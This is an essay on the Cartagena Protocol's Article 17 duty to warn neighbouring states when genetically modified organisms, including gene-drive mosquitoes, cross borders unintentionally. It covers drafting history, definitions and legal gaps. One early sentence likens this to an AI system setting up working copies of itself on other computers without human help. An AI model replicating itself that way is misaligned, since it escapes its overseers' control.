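# The duty to warn other countries when modified organisms escape across borders, and whether it suits AI systems that copy themselves

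## The Cartagena Protocol and its rule on accidental escapes

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is an international treaty about genetically modified organisms that cross national borders. Governments adopted it in January 2000, and it came into force in September 2003. Most of the treaty deals with planned shipments, such as modified seed that one country sells to another for planting, but Article 17 covers accidental crossings. It applies when a modified organism released in one country accidentally crosses into another, or may do so, and is likely to do significant harm there. The country where the release happened must then warn the countries at risk and consult them.

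### Why an escaped organism is not like a chemical spill

The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2000) covers "living modified organisms", or LMOs. It defines an LMO as a living organism with a new combination of genetic material that comes from modern biotechnology. That mostly means laboratory techniques that work directly on DNA, and it excludes ordinary breeding and selection. "Living" covers anything "capable of transferring or replicating genetic material", so viruses count, and the definition expressly includes sterile organisms. A modified maize kernel that can still sprout is an LMO, but flour milled from it is not.

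A chemical that leaks from a factory may spread a long way and last for years, but its quantity cannot increase, whereas a handful of escaped seeds or insects can become a population. The number that escape is therefore a poor guide to the eventual harm, and a response takes the least effort at the start, when there may be little to see. Mackenzie, Burhenne-Guilmin and colleagues, in *An Explanatory Guide to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, point out that certain seeds and invertebrates can lie dormant for a long time, and that a modified crop close to a border can cross it by growing and dispersing.

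At a negotiating session in Montreal in May 1997, the United States cited an existing treaty's consent procedure for hazardous chemicals. Ethiopia replied that biological material was very different and that one country's careless decision could affect its neighbours, according to the *Summary report, 12–16 May 1997* (1997) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers United Nations environmental talks. Not every LMO will multiply, and sterile ones cannot. But the capacity to multiply is what makes early warning so valuable, and an AI system able to set up working copies of itself on other computers without human help would share that capacity.

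### How the treaty came about

The Cartagena Protocol is a separate treaty under the Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992. States must ratify it separately, and only parties to the convention may join. Some governments wanted the convention to require a biosafety treaty, but others would agree only to "consider the need for" one, and the convention adopted that wording. Government experts met in Madrid in July 1995 to consider the question. Most delegations favoured a protocol, and the subjects on which everyone agreed already included the unintended movement of LMOs across borders. Many delegations also supported including liability and compensation, but there was no consensus. The separation of these subjects from unintended movement had a large effect on Article 17.

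A working group negotiated the Protocol over six sessions between July 1996 and February 1999, under the Danish chair Veit Koester. After the fifth session the draft had 43 articles. Fifteen were entirely in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed, and Mackenzie and colleagues count another 650 brackets in the rest. A meeting in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999 was meant to finish the treaty but ended without one, though delegates had agreed to name it after the city. Juan Mayr, the Colombian minister who presided, then spent months brokering between five blocs of countries. They reached a deal in Montreal at 4:50 a.m. on 29 January 2000.

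The Cartagena Protocol has the modestly worded aim of helping to "contribute to ensuring an adequate level of protection" in the transfer, handling and use of living modified organisms (LMOs) that may harm biological diversity. It also takes risks to human health into account and focuses on movement between countries. The treaty endorses the precautionary approach, under which a lack of scientific certainty need not stop a government from acting.

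The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026) shows that the Protocol bound 173 Parties as of 6 July 2026: the European Union and 172 states, including China, India, Brazil, Japan and the United Kingdom. The most recent Party, Sierra Leone, joined in 2020. The states outside the Protocol matter more than their number suggests. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol on Liability* lists the United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia, Chile and Russia among them. All of these except Russia belonged to the Miami Group, a negotiating bloc whose only other member, Uruguay, ratified in 2011.

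Mackenzie and colleagues read Article 17 as requiring a Party to warn every state at risk, whether or not that state has joined the Protocol. On this reading, Mexico, a Party, would have to warn the United States, which has not joined, of a dangerous escape. The United States would owe Mexico no warning under the Protocol, although Mackenzie and colleagues think general international law would still impose some duty to warn.

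### Why consent cannot govern an accident

The Protocol's main procedure is prior consent, which the treaty calls "advance informed agreement". Before the first planned shipment of an LMO for release into another country's environment, the exporting side must notify that country in writing. The importing country then has 90 days to acknowledge the notice. It has 270 days from receiving the notice to approve the import, refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline, and a failure to respond does not count as consent.

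The consent procedure depends on an exporter who can ask, an importer who can refuse, and a shipment that stays put until the answer comes. In an accidental escape, nobody knows in advance that the organism will travel, so nobody files a notice, and a refusal would not stop drifting pollen. By the 270th day, a fast-breeding insect could have bred for many generations in its new territory. The treaty therefore limits the procedure to intentional movements.

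That division was not obvious to everyone at first. In May 1997 Australia and Norway spoke of the consent procedure as covering accidents, while Zambia wanted a separate provision for purely accidental or natural releases, and gave pollen as an example. The final treaty follows Zambia's approach. Once a movement is outside anyone's control, the country of release can still help its neighbours by giving them information, but it has to do so quickly.

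In the Convention on Biological Diversity's Cartagena Protocol, *Article 17. Unintentional Transboundary Movements and Emergency Measures* sets out the duty to warn other countries. The duty applies when a Party knows of a release on its territory that leads, or may lead, to an accidental crossing, and the organism is likely to have significant adverse effects on biodiversity, taking into account risks to human health. As soon as it knows, the Party must warn the affected and potentially affected states, post the warning on the treaty's public register and, where appropriate, tell relevant international organisations. The warning should describe the organism, the release, the possible harm and ways to manage it, and name someone who can answer questions. The Party must also immediately consult the states at risk, so that they can decide how to respond and begin any necessary action, including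 emergency measures. By the day the Protocol takes effect for it, each Party must name a contact point to receive such warnings.

The treaty contains no definition of an "unintentional" movement, a gap that the Parties filled only in 2016.

### The register and the meeting

The public register is the Biosafety Clearing-House, a website where governments post what the Protocol obliges them to share. It holds import decisions, national laws, the contact points for accident warnings and the warnings themselves. A country that approves a modified crop for domestic use must post the decision within 15 days if the crop may be exported for food, feed or processing. If a government misjudges which neighbours an accident puts at risk, a public notice can still reach the ones it left out. Several delegations wanted something like this early on. In the 1997 talks, Norway listed accidental movements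 and releases among the facts that countries should share, and Australia stressed a clearing-house as the way to spread word of them.

The meeting of the Parties makes decisions about how the treaty works. It is formally the conference of the parent convention acting in a second role, so the two are held together. The first meeting ran from 23 to 27 February 2004 in Kuala Lumpur, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's report of the session. The latest closed in Yerevan on 31 October 2026. *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026) lists risk assessment of LMOs among the subjects decided at that conference. The meeting can also settle the meaning of unclear phrases in the treaty, including several in Article 17.

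### Where Article 17 came from

Article 14 of the parent convention already required a country that is the source of "imminent or grave danger or damage" to biodiversity elsewhere to notify the potentially affected states immediately. This duty applies whatever the cause of the danger. At the May 1997 session Switzerland, with Japan's support, argued that Article 14 was enough and that the new treaty need only refer to it.

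Most speakers disagreed, and they gained a stricter duty in Article 17. The Article 14 duty applies only "as far as possible and as appropriate", a qualification that leaves a reluctant government wide discretion and that Article 17 omits. Mackenzie and colleagues add that Article 17 has a lower threshold, "significant adverse effects" rather than imminent or grave danger, and that it spells out the procedure. Article 17 also filled a gap left by a 1992 European convention on industrial accidents, which has its own duty to notify but expressly excludes accidental releases of genetically modified organisms.

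However, Article 17 is weaker than the older Article 14 in two respects. It does not mention areas beyond any country's jurisdiction, such as the high seas, which Article 14 protects. Article 14 also requires the country of origin to "initiate action to prevent or minimize" the danger, whereas Article 17 requires that country to consult the states at risk, which then determine the response. Every Party to the Protocol is also bound by the convention, so the older duty, with its loose qualifying phrase, still applies to all of them.

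The drafting history explains much of that second difference. *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the official record of the negotiations, traces the article back to proposals from the African Group, Norway and Malaysia before the May 1997 session. These proposals already contained the core of the final text, which was a duty to tell affected countries at once and give them the organism's identity, the quantity, the circumstances and the emergency measures needed. Norway added consultation. The European Union wanted the duty to cover only organisms likely to do harm, and pressed for speed.

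Governments then proposed many additions. For the October 1997 session, Australia and Brazil proposed covering known accidental releases inside a country, and Brazil also wanted a provision for a country that merely suspected an organism had crossed into its territory. Malaysia asked for consideration of "socio-economic imperatives" and risks to agriculture. Mexico proposed referring the matter to the rules on state responsibility for environmental damage. Peru thought the insurer and the competent authorities should be responsible for immediate action. Colombia later proposed a duty to prevent further accidental crossings and to minimise the risks of any that had occurred.

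In February 1998, negotiators merged two draft articles, one on accidental movements and one on emergency measures. By then they agreed that the treaty needed a provision, and they broadly agreed on what a warning should contain. They disagreed about what the country of origin should have to do and whether an affected country could demand emergency help from it.

In August 1998 the discussion ran into difficulties over liability and responsibility, and the resulting text no longer mentioned assistance with emergency measures, or action at the expense of the country of origin to limit the damage and prevent further releases. In February 1999 Koester tried to rescue the talks with a clean draft. He cut the duty to prevent accidental releases, the reference to socio-economic well-being, and the words "products thereof", which would have extended the article beyond living things.

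Dropping the prevention duty mattered less than it might seem, because Article 16, on risk management, contains a similar one. It requires each Party to take appropriate measures to prevent accidental crossings, for instance by requiring a risk assessment before an LMO's first release. The Protocol's text on accidents has no such substitute for the dropped provisions on help and money. The official record does not give the motive for each cut, but it is fairly clear that negotiators mostly kept duties to share information, which cost a government little, and dropped those that would have made the country of origin pay for an escape or come close to admitting fault. They left liability to later talks, which produced a supplementary treaty in 2010 that only 55 Parties have joined.

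Nobody then reopened Koester's wording for Article 17, the article on accidents, apart from some tidying by the legal drafters. Negotiators spent the final year on which organisms the treaty should cover, trade in commodity crops, precaution, shipping documents and the treaty's relation to trade law.

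## Accidental, illegal and foreseen border crossings

Article 17 covers only "unintentional" movements of LMOs. The Parties defined "unintentional" movement in Cancun in December 2016. The definition works well for accidents, such as an insect escaping from a laboratory, but much less well when a government approves a release knowing that the organism will probably spread abroad. The hardest case is a mosquito carrying a gene drive, a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of offspring and can therefore spread through a wild population.

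### The definition and why the Parties wanted one

An annex to decision CP-VIII/16, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Unintentional transboundary movements and emergency measures* (2016), defines an unintentional transboundary movement as one in which a living modified organism "has inadvertently crossed the national borders of a Party where" it was released. The annex adds that Article 17's requirements apply only if the organism is likely to do significant harm in the states it reaches or may reach. If a harmless modified petunia seeds itself across a border, that is an unintentional transboundary movement, but nobody has to send a warning.

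"Inadvertently" describes the crossing, so a release can be entirely deliberate and the movement still unintentional.

The Parties came to the definition through practical work on finding escaped organisms. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *What has been done on Unintentional Transboundary Movements and Emergency Measures* describes a work programme on tools for responding to accidental crossings and a network of laboratories that compiled methods for identifying LMOs. A laboratory can identify the type of modified maize found in a field, but the test does not show how it got there. The maize may have blown in, or a trader may have brought it in without a permit, and the Protocol treats the two quite differently.

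In 2014 the Parties therefore asked governments to report actual cases and give their views on what makes a movement unintentional rather than illegal. The request is in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Unintentional transboundary movements and emergency measures*, a decision with the same title as the 2016 one. The Protocol's Compliance Committee, which reviews how well Parties carry out their duties, then proposed wording, which the 2016 definitions replaced.

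Even specialists had mixed illegal movements with unintentional ones. In 2003 Mackenzie and colleagues listed "illegal activities" among the ways an unintentional movement might occur, next to informal local trade and mistakes in handling shipments. The distinction matters because governments report both kinds of movement to the treaty's secretariat. If one country counts smuggled seed as unintentional and its neighbour counts it as illegal, their figures can't be meaningfully combined. The 2016 decision encouraged Parties to use the new definitions in their national reports, and asked the secretariat to match the wording of its questions to those definitions.

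The Parties called these "operational definitions" and deemed it "appropriate to use them" in carrying out the Protocol. This gave the definitions less weight than a ratified amendment, which would have changed the treaty's text. Still, under the general law of treaties, a court must take account of later agreements between the parties about what a treaty means, so a government would find it hard to argue for a very different definition.

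### What makes a movement illegal

Under the other 2016 definition, a movement is illegal if it is "carried out in contravention of the domestic measures to implement the Protocol" that the Party concerned has adopted. The test is whether somebody broke a national law, regardless of intention or harm.

Under Article 25 of the Protocol, a Party that receives LMOs illegally may ask the State of origin to take them back or destroy them at its own expense. Article 17 gives the affected state no such right. Mackenzie and colleagues point out as a weakness that the Protocol does not settle whether the State of origin must agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, by contrast, provides that the responsible country "shall ensure" proper disposal.

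| | Unintentional movement (Article 17) | Illegal movement (Article 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The crossing was inadvertent, and the organism is likely to do significant harm | The movement broke a Party's laws implementing the Protocol |
| Duty of the State of origin | Warn and consult the states at risk | Have laws to prevent such movements and, if appropriate, punish them |
| What an affected state may request | Consultation on how to respond | Return or destruction of the organisms at the State of origin's expense |
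| States outside the Protocol | A Party must warn them too | No rights or duties under the article |
| Public register | The State of origin posts the warning | Each Party posts the cases that concern it |

The difference in cost gives the two governments opposite interests. A country that finds unapproved modified rice in its fields would benefit from having the movement classed as illegal, because it could then ask the State of origin to pay for the clean-up. The State of origin would rather call it an accident, particularly if the rice is unlikely to do significant harm, because in that case it has no duties under either article.

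Because the test of illegality depends on national law, the same consignment can be illegal on one side of a border and legal on the other. If a Party has never passed biosafety legislation, a shipment can bypass the Protocol's consent procedure entirely and still not be "illegal" in this sense, because it breaks no domestic measure. Mackenzie and colleagues noticed this in 2003, and the 2016 wording did not close this gap. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the Parties acknowledged at their ninth meeting that some of them lacked fully working biosafety systems, and that this might limit their ability to carry out Article 17.

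The two definitions can also overlap. One depends on whether the crossing was inadvertent and the other on whether it broke the law, and a person can break an import law without knowing it. The 2016 decision does not require a government to apply only one definition. If a lorry driver unknowingly takes dangerous modified seed into a country that bans it, the State of origin may have to warn its neighbour under Article 17, and the neighbour may ask it to remove the seed under Article 25.

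### Crossings that have not happened yet, and states outside the treaty

Article 17 already applies when a release "may lead" to a crossing, but the 2016 definition covers an organism that "has" crossed. A reluctant government could try to exploit this difference by arguing that no unintentional movement has occurred until somebody finds the organism abroad, so there is no reason to warn anyone before then.

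The argument is weak. The definition describes an event, and Article 17 requires a warning when a release may lead to that event, so the duty can apply before the event happens. The Parties also repeated the words "leads or may lead" elsewhere in the same decision, when they urged each other to share guidance on emergency measures. The definition also includes "potentially affected" states. It would be strange for a decision meant to help carry out the duty to remove its most useful part, the advance warning that gives a neighbour time to prepare.

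Articles 17 and 25 also differ in whether they cover countries that have not joined the Protocol. For most purposes, Article 3(k) defines a transboundary movement as one from one Party to another. For Article 17, and for Article 24 on trade with non-Parties, the term also includes movements between Parties and non-Parties. The view that a Party must warn every state at risk rests on this wording. The exception does not extend to Article 25, so a non-Party that receives an illegal consignment cannot use the Protocol to demand its removal. It has to rely on general international law or on a separate agreement with the other country.

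The 2016 definition is narrower than Article 3(k) for movements from non-Parties to Parties. It covers only organisms released in the territory of a Party, so it excludes an insect released in a non-Party that flies into a Party. That makes little practical difference, since the Protocol could not have bound the non-Party anyway.

The duty is harder to apply when an organism crosses several borders in turn. Suppose somebody releases an organism in one Party, it breeds in a second, and its descendants move into a third. The definition refers only to the borders of the country of release. The first country should warn the third if it can foresee that the organism may get that far. It is unclear whether the second country also owes a warning. It may well have better information by then, but it could point out that nobody released anything on its territory. Its older duty under Article 14 of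 the parent convention would be a firmer basis for requiring a warning.

### Accidental releases, lawful releases and some ordinary cases

An unintentional crossing can begin with an accidental release, as when a modified fish gets out of a tank, or with a lawful release that is not kept within the country. Article 17 covers both, but governments will usually find the accidental release easier to recognise because it has a date, a place and somebody who ought to report it. After a lawful release, there may be no moment at which anything goes wrong, and the first sign may be an organism turning up where nobody expected it.

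The duty to warn under Article 17 depends on an "occurrence" that results in a release. Mackenzie and colleagues suggest that this could be an accidental release, a failure of measures meant to control a risk, or the discovery that an organism is spreading unexpectedly within the country. On their reading, the planned introduction of an LMO would not itself be an occurrence unless somebody had already identified it as a possible source of an accidental crossing. Planting an approved crop in the middle of a large country therefore does not call for a warning.

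Wind can carry pollen from an approved field of modified maize into a neighbouring country. This crossing is unintentional because the farmer, who planted the maize on purpose, did not arrange for its pollen to travel. A pollen grain counts as a living organism because it can transfer genetic material. If it fertilises a maize plant across the border, the resulting seed is also an LMO, because a plant that acquires the new genetic combination through ordinary breeding still counts as one. A permit for such a field may require a buffer zone, or border rows of unmodified plants to catch the pollen. If the farmer ploughs up the buffer zone, a control measure has failed and the government has an occurrence to consider. It owes a warning only if the pollen is likely to do significant harm, which is more plausible where wild relatives of the crop grow nearby than where there is only commercial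 maize.

Seed that a farmer carries across the same border is harder to classify, and the answer depends mostly on what the farmer knew. Someone who buys modified seed in one country and takes it home to plant in another has moved it intentionally, and the movement is illegal if it breaks either country's rules. Someone who carries a sack of grain without knowing that it contains modified kernels meant to move the grain but not an LMO. The better view is that the LMO crossed inadvertently, since otherwise contamination of ordinary trade could never count as unintentional, and informal trade was among the routes that Mackenzie and colleagues had in mind. The definition also requires the organism to have been released in the country it left. A crop grown there easily meets this requirement. If the grain came off a ship and went into a sack without anyone planting or spilling it, there may have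 been no release before the farmer reached the border.

An escape from a laboratory is the clearest case of accidental release. The Protocol calls laboratory work "contained use", which means work under specific measures that effectively limit an organism's contact with the outside environment and its impact there. If a modified mosquito leaves through a torn screen, those measures have failed and an accidental release has taken place. The government must then judge whether the mosquito may reach another country and is likely to do harm there. A few sterile males in a city far from any border probably pose no such risk, but fertile females in a town on a border river might do so within days, and the government would have to warn its neighbour without waiting for one to be found there. If the laboratory had been operating without a licence, that would be an offence at home, but the escape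 would still count as accidental and not as an illegal shipment.

### How a gene drive spreads

None of these organisms was supposed to leave. With a gene drive, spreading is how the technology works.

A mosquito has two copies of most of its genes, one from each parent, and passes on one of the two at random. If only one copy carries a modification, about half the offspring inherit it. An engineered gene drive contains instructions for a molecular tool, usually CRISPR, that cuts the matching chromosome where the drive would sit. The cell repairs the cut using the chromosome with the drive as a template, which copies the drive across. When this happens in the cells that make eggs and sperm, nearly all the offspring inherit the drive, and the process repeats in each of them.

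A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the share of gene copies in a population that carry the drive, and let *c* be the share of ordinary copies that the drive converts in mosquitoes that inherited it from one parent only. If mosquitoes mate at random and the drive does them no harm, a fraction *p*² of them have two copies and always pass the drive on. A fraction 2*p*(1 − *p*) have one copy, and they pass it on with probability (1 + *c*)/2. Adding these together gives the share in the next generation:

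*p* + *c* × *p*(1 − *p*)

With no conversion, *c* is zero and the share never changes, so an ordinary harmless gene that starts at 1% would still be at about 1% after ten generations. If *c* is 90% and the drive starts in 1% of gene copies, its share is about 7% after three generations, 22% after five, 58% after seven and 99% after ten.

The same formula shows why a border offers so little protection. If the first mosquitoes to reach the neighbouring country bring the drive to only 0.1% of gene copies there, a tenth of the original starting share, the drive takes eleven generations to reach a majority instead of seven. Mosquito generations last a few weeks, so cutting the number of arrivals by nine tenths delays the outcome by only a few months.

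Real drives reduce the number of offspring their carriers have. If mosquitoes with one copy of the drive leave a fraction *s* fewer offspring than others, a rare drive still spreads as long as (1 + *c*)(1 − *s*) exceeds 1. With 90% conversion (*c* = 0.9), *s* would have to be above about 47% to stop it. Some mosquitoes may also have or acquire a version of the target gene that the drive cannot cut, and a handful of arrivals can die out by chance. Researchers have proposed drives that weaken over the generations, or that spread only when they start above a certain share of the population. These should be easier to keep within one country.

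Published models that include such complications still predict spread between populations. Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive in wild populations*, modelled resistance and found that it could keep a drive from taking over a large population completely, but that a small release would still often invade the local population and then others that exchanged very few migrants with it. North, Burt and Godfray (2019), in *Modelling the potential of genetic control of malaria mosquitoes at national scale*, simulated a drive that biases mosquitoes' offspring towards males across a million square kilometres of West Africa, including all of Burkina Faso. Repeated releases over a few years in a small fraction of settlements could greatly reduce mosquito numbers across the whole area, although the effect varied from place to place,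 partly with the length and severity of the dry season. These are simulations, since nobody has released a gene-drive mosquito in the wild. But the simulated area spans several countries, and the predicted benefit depends on the drive spreading far beyond the villages where people release it.

### Is a foreseen crossing "unintentional"?

A government might approve the release of a gene-drive mosquito fifty kilometres from its border when its own risk assessment predicts that the drive will reach the neighbouring country within a year. The release would be intentional, but whether the crossing would be "inadvertent" depends on how one reads the word.

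On the more natural reading of the Protocol, a crossing is unintentional if nobody is trying to bring it about, even if everyone foresees it. For Mackenzie and colleagues, the key question is whether the movement across the border is deliberate, and they accept that a deliberate release can lead to an unintentional crossing. Article 16 also supports this reading. It calls for a risk assessment before a first release to guard against unintentional crossings, which would be pointless if predicting a crossing made it intentional. The reading also makes practical sense, because if foresight took a crossing outside Article 17, a government that had studied the risk carefully would owe its neighbours less than one that had not.

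On the other hand, "inadvertently" is a strained description of a crossing that the permit application shows on a map. Some legal systems treat a near-certain result as intended. English criminal law, for example, allows a jury to find that a person intended a result they knew to be virtually certain. The argument for treating the crossing as intended is stronger if the project aims to suppress malaria across a whole region, because the crossing is then part of the plan.

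On the second reading, the mosquito's crossing is intentional. The Protocol defines an export as an intentional movement from one Party to another, so the prior consent procedure would apply and the neighbour could refuse the crossing. The procedure would fit badly in some ways, since nobody in the neighbouring country has arranged to receive mosquitoes. But before the release, the mosquitoes can be kept in their cages for 270 days while the neighbour decides. The usual objection to requiring consent for an escape, that the organism will cross before the neighbour answers, therefore does not apply.

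The 2016 definition does not resolve the question, because "inadvertently" means little more than "unintentionally". The most defensible approach is probably to look at what the people responsible are trying to do. If they would prefer the organism not to cross the border, its crossing is unintentional, however likely it is, and Article 17 applies. If they want it to spread abroad, the crossing is much closer to an export. It would make no sense to exempt a foreseen crossing from both sets of rules on the grounds that it is too predictable to be an accident and too passive to be an export.

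### Consulting before a release

Even if Article 17 does apply to the gene-drive mosquito, the warning may come too late to be of much use, because the duty begins only on the day of release. The duty also applies only if the mosquito is likely to do significant harm. A government that has approved the release will normally have decided that such harm is unlikely, and so will believe it has nothing to warn anyone about. The neighbour may disagree, but the duty to warn falls on the government that approved the release.

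Consulting another country before a release gives it a chance to influence whether the release happens, where, and with which design, while a warning after an escape gives it time only to limit the damage. This difference matters more for gene drives than for most modified organisms because a drive may be impossible to recall. A country that learned of an escaped crop could search for the plants and pull them up, but it is not obvious what it could do about a drive already spreading through its mosquitoes.

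There is a credible legal argument that such consultation is already compulsory. Mackenzie and colleagues thought in 2003 that customary international law, the unwritten law that binds all states, "would appear to require prior consultation" when somebody has identified a planned release as a possible source of an accidental crossing. They tied this to the general duty to prevent harm to other countries, which begins at the planning stage. The law has since moved towards their view. In a 2015 judgment on disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over a road and works on a river, the International Court of Justice held that a state must assess activities that risk significant harm across a border. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the potentially affected country and consult it in good faith, where that is necessary to work out how to prevent or reduce the harm. No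 court has applied this rule to a gene drive.

Supporters of early release can correctly reply that this rule also has a threshold, since the law doesn't require a country to consult its neighbour if the assessment finds no risk of significant harm. But the country still has good reason to consult. A mosquito's effect on the neighbour's wildlife and health depends on local conditions that the neighbour knows best, so an assessment made without its help is less likely to be right.

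A more serious objection is that many people could die while a consultation dragged on. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. The mosquitoes that carry it live across much of the continent, so the government planning a release might have to consult a very long list of states, and any one of them could hold up something the others wanted. Part of the answer is that the government does not need the other states' consent. It has to listen and respond in good faith, and may then go ahead. Research on a drive takes years before release, so talks that start early need not add to the delay. Neighbours could also agree on a regional procedure in advance, as the Protocol allows, to avoid a separate negotiation for each release.

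The objection is a good one against requiring full prior consent, because a veto for every state a drive might eventually reach would probably mean no drive was ever released, and the countries with the most malaria would lose the most. Yet consultation without a veto leaves a neighbour that sincerely objects with no way to keep the mosquito out. It is hard to see how any procedure could avoid this problem, because a drive that spreads on its own cannot be reliably confined to one side of a border. The designs meant to stay local are attractive partly for that reason.

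### Guidance, and the politics around it

The Parties have so far dealt with gene drives through advice on risk assessment. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2024), a decision adopted in Cali, Colombia, on 30 October, they welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing organisms with engineered gene drives case by case. They invited governments to use the guidance and report on how useful it was, and asked the secretariat to organise training. They also called for decision-makers to consider related issues in the guidance, including the traditional knowledge of indigenous peoples and local communities.

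The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *COP 16 highlights* praised the guidance as science-based and in line with international best practice. *Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop* (Lim, 2025), published by the campaign group Third World Network, reported fears that it was not precautionary enough for organisms that spread themselves. Both groups have a stake in the outcome. For a neighbouring country, it may matter more that the guidance is voluntary. It can help a government assess a release properly, but it does not oblige that government to consult anyone.

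A host country can stop a project on its own territory, as Burkina Faso did with Target Malaria. This international research consortium had worked there for more than a decade towards a gene-drive mosquito, starting with modified mosquitoes that carried no drive. In August 2025 it released some of these in a village, with the approval of the national regulators. Later that month the government ordered the project to stop all its work in the country. The mosquitoes could not have spread as a gene drive does, so the dispute was domestic and did not test any duty to other states. But if the project had gone on to release a gene drive there, none of Burkina Faso's six neighbours would have had a comparable power to stop it.

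Two months later, government experts met in Panama City to prepare the next decision on risk assessment. A group of specialists had identified seven more topics the Parties might want advice on. These included modified fish, algae and microorganisms, which could all be hard to keep within a border, and organisms that carry genome-editing machinery to control pests or diseases. An early negotiating text, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management of living modified organisms* (2025), proposed full guidance on fish and microorganisms and shorter technical notes on two other topics.

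Lim reported that many countries from Africa, Asia, Latin America and Europe supported more guidance, but that Panama, New Zealand and Brazil opposed it. Brazil feared that the growing amount of guidance would become a barrier to trade. Several African governments said they needed training and staff more than new documents. Delegates could not agree whether the 2024 gene-drive guidance should be the only basis for training or one source among several. The Convention on Biological Diversity draft that went to the Parties proposed at most two new sets of guidance. Both this proposal and the list of possible topics were in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed.

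The Parties reached a decision on risk assessment in Yerevan a year later, according to the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity. The earlier dispute was over how much voluntary advice to write. The negotiating text from Panama City contained no duty to consult neighbouring countries before releasing an organism expected to reach them.

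## When the duty to warn begins

Without a duty to consult before a release, a neighbouring country depends on being warned afterwards. Article 17 requires that warning only when all its conditions are met, from the government's knowledge of a release to the likely harm abroad. A government that finds one of them unmet owes no warning. Governments that reported a release but sent no warning have usually explained that the organism was unlikely to cross a border, or that it was unlikely to do much harm.

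### What a government has to know

Article 17 requires the warning "as soon as the Party knows of the above situation", which Mackenzie and colleagues take to mean immediately. The situation includes a crossing that "may" happen and harm that is "likely". Both are predictions, which nobody can know in the way they know that a cage is empty, so the sensible reading is that the duty begins once officials have the facts that make the predictions reasonable. A ministry that wants more time should not be able to delay the warning, perhaps for months, by arguing that it doesn't know the likely harm until it has finished a risk assessment.

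It is harder to say whether "knows" also covers what a government should have found out. The plain wording suggests not. Lawyers have a familiar phrase for the wider idea, and *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of draft rules from the United Nations' International Law Commission, uses it: a state answers for a risk that it "must know or should have known" about. Article 17 uses only "knows". The European Union's version of the duty, in a chapter of a 2003 regulation headed *Unintentional Transboundary Movement of GMOs*, is no wider, since it begins when a member state "becomes aware" of the occurrence.

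A government that says it did not know about an escape may still be at fault. Mackenzie and colleagues read "knows" together with the continuing duty to prevent accidental crossings, which requires governments to monitor modified organisms on their territory. They add that the circumstances may show that a government knew, even if it does not admit it. If officials never monitored the organisms, the affected state can complain about that failure, even if it cannot show that the warning was late.

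Such a complaint would be harder to win against a poor country. The International Law Commission expects less of a state with few resources, but it expects a minimum of vigilance from every government. Six Parties told the treaty's secretariat they had little or no capacity to detect LMOs, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Unintentional Transboundary Movements of Living Modified Organisms and Emergency Measures* (2012).

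A company often knows about an escape before any official does. Under Article 17, the duty to warn depends on what the Party knows, and a private company is not the Party, so a company that hides an escape also keeps the duty from starting. But the article also requires each Party to "take appropriate measures" to notify, which Mackenzie and colleagues read as requiring whatever laws and administrative arrangements are needed to make notification work. A law that obliges operators to report escapes at once is an obvious candidate. A government that has no such law is partly to blame if it doesn't learn of an escape.

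A government may also learn of a risk long after the release. The International Law Commission points out that a safe activity may come to involve a risk when science advances. If researchers discover that an organism that escaped five years ago damages wild plants abroad, it would be odd if the age of the escape excused a government that learns of their findings from passing them on.

### Jurisdiction and release

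An occurrence anywhere on a Party's territory is under that Party's jurisdiction. Mackenzie and colleagues also include occurrences in the territorial sea and the maritime zones beyond it, on aircraft registered in the country, and on ships flying its flag. The escape of a modified salmon from a fish farm well offshore would therefore count. The company's nationality doesn't matter, so when a German firm plants the wrong potatoes in Sweden, Sweden has to consider whether to warn.

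Article 17 refers only to a state's "jurisdiction", while the parent convention's older duty to warn also refers to its "control". The International Law Commission uses "control" for cases such as military occupation, where a state runs a territory without any legal right to it. It is unclear whether an occupying government would owe a warning under Article 17, though it would still have the older duty.

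The Protocol does not define "release" either. An organism that has left a laboratory or been planted in a field has plainly been released, but pet fish are a less clear case. Denmark and Estonia reported sales of genetically modified aquarium fish, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Review of consistency of information between the fourth national reports* (2024). A fish in a home aquarium is not in the outside environment, but it is not in "contained use" like a laboratory animal either. A careful government would probably treat the sale itself as a release, because it cannot then control where buyers empty their tanks.

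### A crossing that may happen

The condition about crossing is easy to meet because it requires only that the release "may lead" to one. Mackenzie and colleagues suggest that officials can sometimes presume this when the release was close to a border. Farther inland it may be difficult to establish, and they would apply the precautionary approach where nobody knows how far an organism can spread. Organisms can cross through trade as well as by wind and water. One Party told the secretariat about an illegal release of modified maize near a border where people trade informally.

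Mexico and the Netherlands both relied on this condition. Each reported an accidental release around 2011 and took steps to contain the organisms. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's 2012 account, each considered its release not likely to lead to an unintentional crossing, and concluded that Article 17 required nothing more. But Article 17 applies "likely" to the harm, and requires only that a crossing may happen. A release with a one in ten chance of reaching the next country meets that test, even though it is unlikely to cross.

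The secretariat's summary does not prove that either government broke the rule. It may not repeat the governments' own wording, and it does not identify the organisms. If the containment worked at once, there may have been no real possibility of a crossing by the time officials understood what had happened. Still, the two cases show how easily a government can replace a low test with a higher one when nobody outside checks its reasoning.

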